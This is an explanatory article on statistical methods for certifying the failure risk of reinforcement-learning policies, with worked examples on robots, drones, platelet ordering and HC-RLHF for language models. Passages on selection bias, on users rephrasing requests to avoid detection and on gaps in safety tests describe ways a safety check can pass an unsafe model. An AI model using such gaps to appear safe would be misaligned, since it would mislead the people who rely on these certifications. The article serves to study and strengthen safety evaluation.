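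### Runs without a failure

Suppose the prospecting robot completes n outings without a fall. If the outings are independent and its risk is ρ, the probability of such a record is (1 − ρ)ⁿ. A user who wants 95 percent confidence that the risk is below δ needs enough outings that a robot with a risk of δ would have at most a 5 percent chance of completing them all:

(1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − δ)

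For δ = 0.01 the right-hand side is 298.1, so the robot needs 299 outings without a fall. Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, the robot needs about 3/δ such outings when δ is small.

Measuring a probability of failure takes far more runs than showing that it is below a limit. Estimating a probability ρ with a typical error of 10 percent of its value takes about (1 − ρ)/(0.01ρ) runs, according to Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*.

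| Risk | Failure-free runs to show it is lower | Runs to measure it within about 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 1,900 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 99,900 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 100 million |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 100 billion |

At ten seconds per episode, 299 episodes take 50 minutes and 3 million take almost a year.

The failure-free test also rejects many good policies. A robot with a risk of 0.005, half the limit, gets through 299 outings without a fall only 22 percent of the time. To pass 95 percent of the time, its risk would have to be about 0.00017. A longer test can permit one fall in 473 outings, or two in 628, at the same confidence. But the user has to choose the number of outings and permitted falls beforehand, because extending the test after each fall gives an unsafe robot extra chances to pass. The policy also has to stay fixed, because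 runs of an earlier version are not a sample of the current one.

### A measured risk just under the limit

Brázdil and colleagues evaluated their planner, RAlph, over 1,000 episodes per setting, and in the smallest maze it had a measured risk of 0.094 under a limit of 0.1. The standard error, or typical distance between the measured and the true risk, is

√(0.094 × 0.906 / 1,000) ≈ 0.009

This is larger than the gap of 0.006 between the measurement and the limit. A policy with a true risk of exactly 0.1 would fail 94 times or fewer in about 28 percent of such evaluations.

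A binomial tail bound makes the comparison precise. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the highest risk at which the probability of seeing so few failures is still at least a chosen value, here 5 percent. For 94 failures in 1,000 episodes, the bound is about 0.11, so the evaluation doesn't establish that RAlph met its limit, although it may well have. Showing that it did would take roughly 6,500 episodes with the same failure rate.

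The same number of episodes is enough when the measured risk is further below the limit. In the random walk with 50 wealth levels, RAlph's measured risk was 0.035, and the upper bound of about 0.046 is still under the limit of 0.05. In the smallest maze with a limit of zero, RAlph never failed, but this shows only that its risk was below about 0.003, because no number of runs can establish a risk of exactly zero.

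### Choosing the best of many policies

These calculations assume that the user tests only one policy. Suppose a developer trains 20 policies, each with a true risk of 0.06, and runs each for 1,000 episodes. The measured risks will scatter around 0.06 with a standard error of 0.0075, and the lowest of the 20 will average about 0.046. A developer who keeps that policy and reports its score will appear to have met a limit of 0.05, although the true risk of every policy exceeds it.

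The failure-free test has the same weakness. A policy with a risk of 0.01 has a 5 percent chance of passing the 299-run test by luck. If 20 such policies are tested, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. A search over penalty weights can have this bias whenever it uses the same episodes to select the weight and measure the risk.

The developer can remove the bias by choosing a policy by any method and then testing it on 299 new episodes. If that policy fails the test and the developer moves on to the runner-up, the bias returns. Alternatively, the developer can divide the permitted 5 percent error among all 20 policies, which raises the requirement to 597 failure-free runs for each.

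### Making failures more common in a simulator

Importance sampling needs fewer runs because it simulates conditions in which failure is common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a strong gust hits the robot on one outing in 1,000, the robot falls in a fifth of those outings, and it never falls otherwise. Its risk of falling is therefore 0.0002 per outing. A tester can simulate a gust in half of all outings and count each fall as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a fall. In 1,000 simulated outings the robot falls about 100 times, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0002. The typical error is about 9.5 percent of the risk, and ordinary simulation would need about 555,000 outings to be as accurate.

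In longer tasks, Corso and colleagues let a second learner control the disturbances, such as a pedestrian's movements or the noise in a car's sensors. The learner first treats the worst runs as failures, even if nothing has gone wrong in them, then tightens the definition until only real failures count. Each run's weight is the product of one ratio per step. Over 100 steps, ratios of 1.1 multiply to about 13,800 and ratios of 0.9 to about 0.00003, so a few runs can dominate the estimate. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, write that existing methods did not scale to long tasks with many states. Their method chooses disturbances based on the current state, and it gave more accurate estimates than the alternatives on four test systems.

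A cause of failure that the tester overlooks is more dangerous than noise. If the robot's brakes also fail on three outings in 10,000, and each brake failure sends it into the ravine, its true risk is 0.0005. A tester who simulates only gusts will still get 0.0002, with a small estimated error. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a test problem with three separate failure regions, where adaptive methods easily miss the third and so give a biased estimate. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) spreads its search by making the parts of its sampling distribution repel one another. Its method needs no advance knowledge of where failures lie and was accurate on its test problems, but finding some failure regions doesn't rule out others.

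Dietrich and colleagues protect against this by drawing a share 1 − α of the runs from ordinary conditions. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α), and the risk is, with probability at least 1 − β, no more than

Z + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

where N is the number of runs, Z is the average weight, counting safe runs as zero, and V is the variance of those weights. The last term is the price of reweighting. With 10,000 runs, half of them altered, and 95 percent confidence, it is 0.0017 even if nothing ever fails. Ten thousand ordinary runs without a failure would give a bound of 0.0003. The method therefore pays off only if the altered conditions actually produce failures.

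Dietrich and colleagues ran a million simulations of a drone that had to stay within a range of heights, and calculated an upper bound of 0.0138 on the probability of failure. Simple counting gave an upper bound of 0.0143, and the true probability was about 0.0137. The improvement was small partly because the failure region their program had learned missed some of the failures.

Other methods estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes subset simulation, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more frequent ones. Suppose one outing in ten comes within two meters of the rim, one in ten of those comes within one meter, one in ten of those within 30 centimeters, and one in ten of those ends in a fall. The risk of a fall is then 0.1⁴ = 0.0001. A simulator can copy the runs that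 reach each level and continue them from there, as *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) does for failures in communication networks. With 1,000 runs per level, the typical error would be about 19 percent if the levels were independent, and ordinary simulation would need about 278,000 runs to match that. In practice the copied runs share a history, which makes the error larger. The method also needs a measure of danger that rises before the failure, and distance from the rim would not work for a brake fault because it gives no warning of one.

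### Generated scenarios

A tester can also look for situations where a policy's safety is most uncertain. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, record 1,000 runs of a trained policy and compress each state into a short list of numbers, using a neural network that can also generate new states. They draw a strict boundary around the compressed states that look safe and a more lenient boundary outside it. The policy then trains further from starting points that lead to states between the two boundaries, and the algorithm calculates new bounds. "Probably approximately safe" means that, with a chosen confidence, the probability of a violation is within the stated bounds.

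Extra training on the generated scenarios narrowed the 99.9 percent confidence bounds on the probability of failure from 0.11–0.41 to 0.09–0.18 for a four-legged robot, and from 0.21–0.48 to 0.10–0.15 for a pole balanced on a cart. After ordinary further training, the bounds were 0.20–0.45 for the robot and 0.21–0.43 for the pole. This suggests that the generated scenarios were useful for training, but neither policy met a 5 percent limit, since even the lower bounds are well above it.

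The guarantee comes from a theorem that extends the failure-free test. If the boundary has one adjustable parameter and no run violates the constraints, the theorem gives the same bound as the test, about 0.007 for 1,000 runs at this confidence. With 11 parameters the bound rises to about 0.024, because a flexible boundary can fit the sample by chance. But Prashant and Easwaran use a simplified formula, which gives a bound of zero in the one-parameter case. No finite sample can justify that bound, so the published bounds may be too low. The guarantee also assumes that the sampled runs are representative of those in deployment.

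### Calculating risk from a model

If the transition probabilities are known, a computer can calculate the risk without any test runs. Gross (2026) did this in *COOL-MC* for a policy that orders blood platelets, which expire within five days. Starting from the initial state, the program looks up the policy's order, adds every state that the day's random demand could lead to, and repeats this from each new state. The result is a chain of states with known transition probabilities. A model checker, a program that tests such a chain against a formal requirement, then calculates the probability of ever reaching a failure state.

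The chain had 5,209 states, compared with 1,684,220 in the full model. The probability that the stock ran out within 200 steps was 0.029, which is below a 5 percent limit and has no sampling error. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) explains that model checkers can also find the lowest risk any policy can attain. For the platelets, this minimum was about 3 in 10 billion, so the trained policy was far from the safest possible. Measuring a risk that small to within 10 percent would take about 300 billion episodes.

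The calculation also shows how testing in stages could mislead. In about half of all stockouts, the stock fell from five or more units to zero in a single step. A method that copies runs only once stock is low would do little to help find those stockouts.

A calculated risk is only as accurate as the model. Gross cuts off daily demand at 20 units, but under the original distribution, demand would exceed 20 units on about one Wednesday in 10,000. That is some 300,000 times as likely as 3 in 10 billion. The smaller figure therefore describes the model better than it describes the blood bank, whose demand data came from a single region of the Netherlands.

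If the model is estimated from data, the calculated risk is again subject to sampling error. *RECREG* proves that, given enough data, a risk calculated from estimated transition probabilities is close to the true risk with high probability. However, small errors at each step add up over a long episode, just as small risks do.

The other obstacle is scalability, which *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls the dominant bottleneck for checking behavior over many steps. The most mature tools check whether a policy could choose an unsafe action in a given region of states, but a policy can pass every such check and still fail over a long run as small errors compound. Methods that bound the risk without listing every state can overstate it. For example, the learned barrier function of Majumdar and colleagues guaranteed only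 a 72.9 percent chance of safety for a four-legged robot that incurred no safety cost in tests.

### A test before release

Some methods make the check part of the algorithm, which returns a policy only if it passes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies this idea to language models. The algorithm, HC-RLHF, sets aside part of its data before training. It trains a model on the rest to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score under a limit. It then scores the trained model's responses to the held-out prompts and calculates

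upper bound = average score + t × s/√m

where s is the standard deviation of the scores, m is the number of held-out prompts, and t depends on the chosen confidence. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm releases the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

Suppose the limit is zero, the average score is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 5. At 90 percent confidence, t is about 1.28. With 4,000 prompts, the upper bound on the average score is −0.10, which is below the limit, so the model passes. With 400 prompts, the bound is 0.12, which is above the limit, so the algorithm rejects the model for lack of evidence.

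HC-RLHF uses a stricter limit during training to avoid producing models that fail the final test. The margin is wider than the test requires because repeated evaluation on the training data makes a model look safer than it is, the same bias that affects the best of 20 policies. The stricter limit didn't make the models less helpful. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged a 3-billion-parameter model trained with HC-RLHF more helpful than one trained with Safe RLHF in 55 cases and less helpful in 30.

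The experiment that tested the guarantee allowed a 10 percent chance of releasing an unsafe model, and none of its 30 trials released one. By the failure-free test, 29 independent trials without a failure are just enough to show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 10 percent. However, the trials drew their training sets by resampling, so they may not have been fully independent. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment gives no evidence of how well that test catches unsafe models.

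Like the constraint in Safe RLHF, the test limits an average score from a learned model of harm, not the probability of a harmful response. To check that probability, a developer could have people label the held-out responses and apply the binomial bound. If 299 responses to randomly chosen prompts were all harmless, the developer could be 95 percent confident that the probability was below 1 percent, provided the labels were right and users kept sending the same kinds of prompts. HC-RLHF makes the same assumption about prompts, so its guarantee can weaken if harmful requests become more common or users rephrase them to avoid detection.

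### When the environment or the definition of failure is wrong

More test runs reduce sampling error, but they can't reveal a risk that is absent from the test environment. Dietrich and colleagues simulated a car that must brake to avoid hitting the one in front. They began with a set of starting positions and speeds from which the car should always stop in time if it can brake at 8 meters per second squared, which is typical of hard braking. They then reduced the braking to 3 meters per second squared, typical of highway driving, and simulated 100 million starts drawn evenly from the same set. The car crashed in 0.845 percent of them.

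Under the original assumption, the car would pass a test of any length that allows no failures. After 2,995 runs without a failure, its developer could state with 95 percent confidence that the risk was below 0.001, and would be correct for the test environment. With weaker brakes, the risk is more than eight times that limit. It could be even higher on a real road, because the crashes came from starts near the edge of the set, and drivers who follow closely start there more often than under uniform sampling.

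The test also can't detect an error in the set of failure states. In the platelet model, failure means the total stock is zero after the day's demand has been met as far as possible and the new delivery has arrived. Suppose the blood bank starts a Wednesday with 12 units and has more on order for Thursday. Demand has about a 6 percent probability of exceeding 12 units, in which case some patients have to wait or go without. Because the delivery arrives before the program checks the stock, none of those shortages count toward the calculated risk of 0.029.
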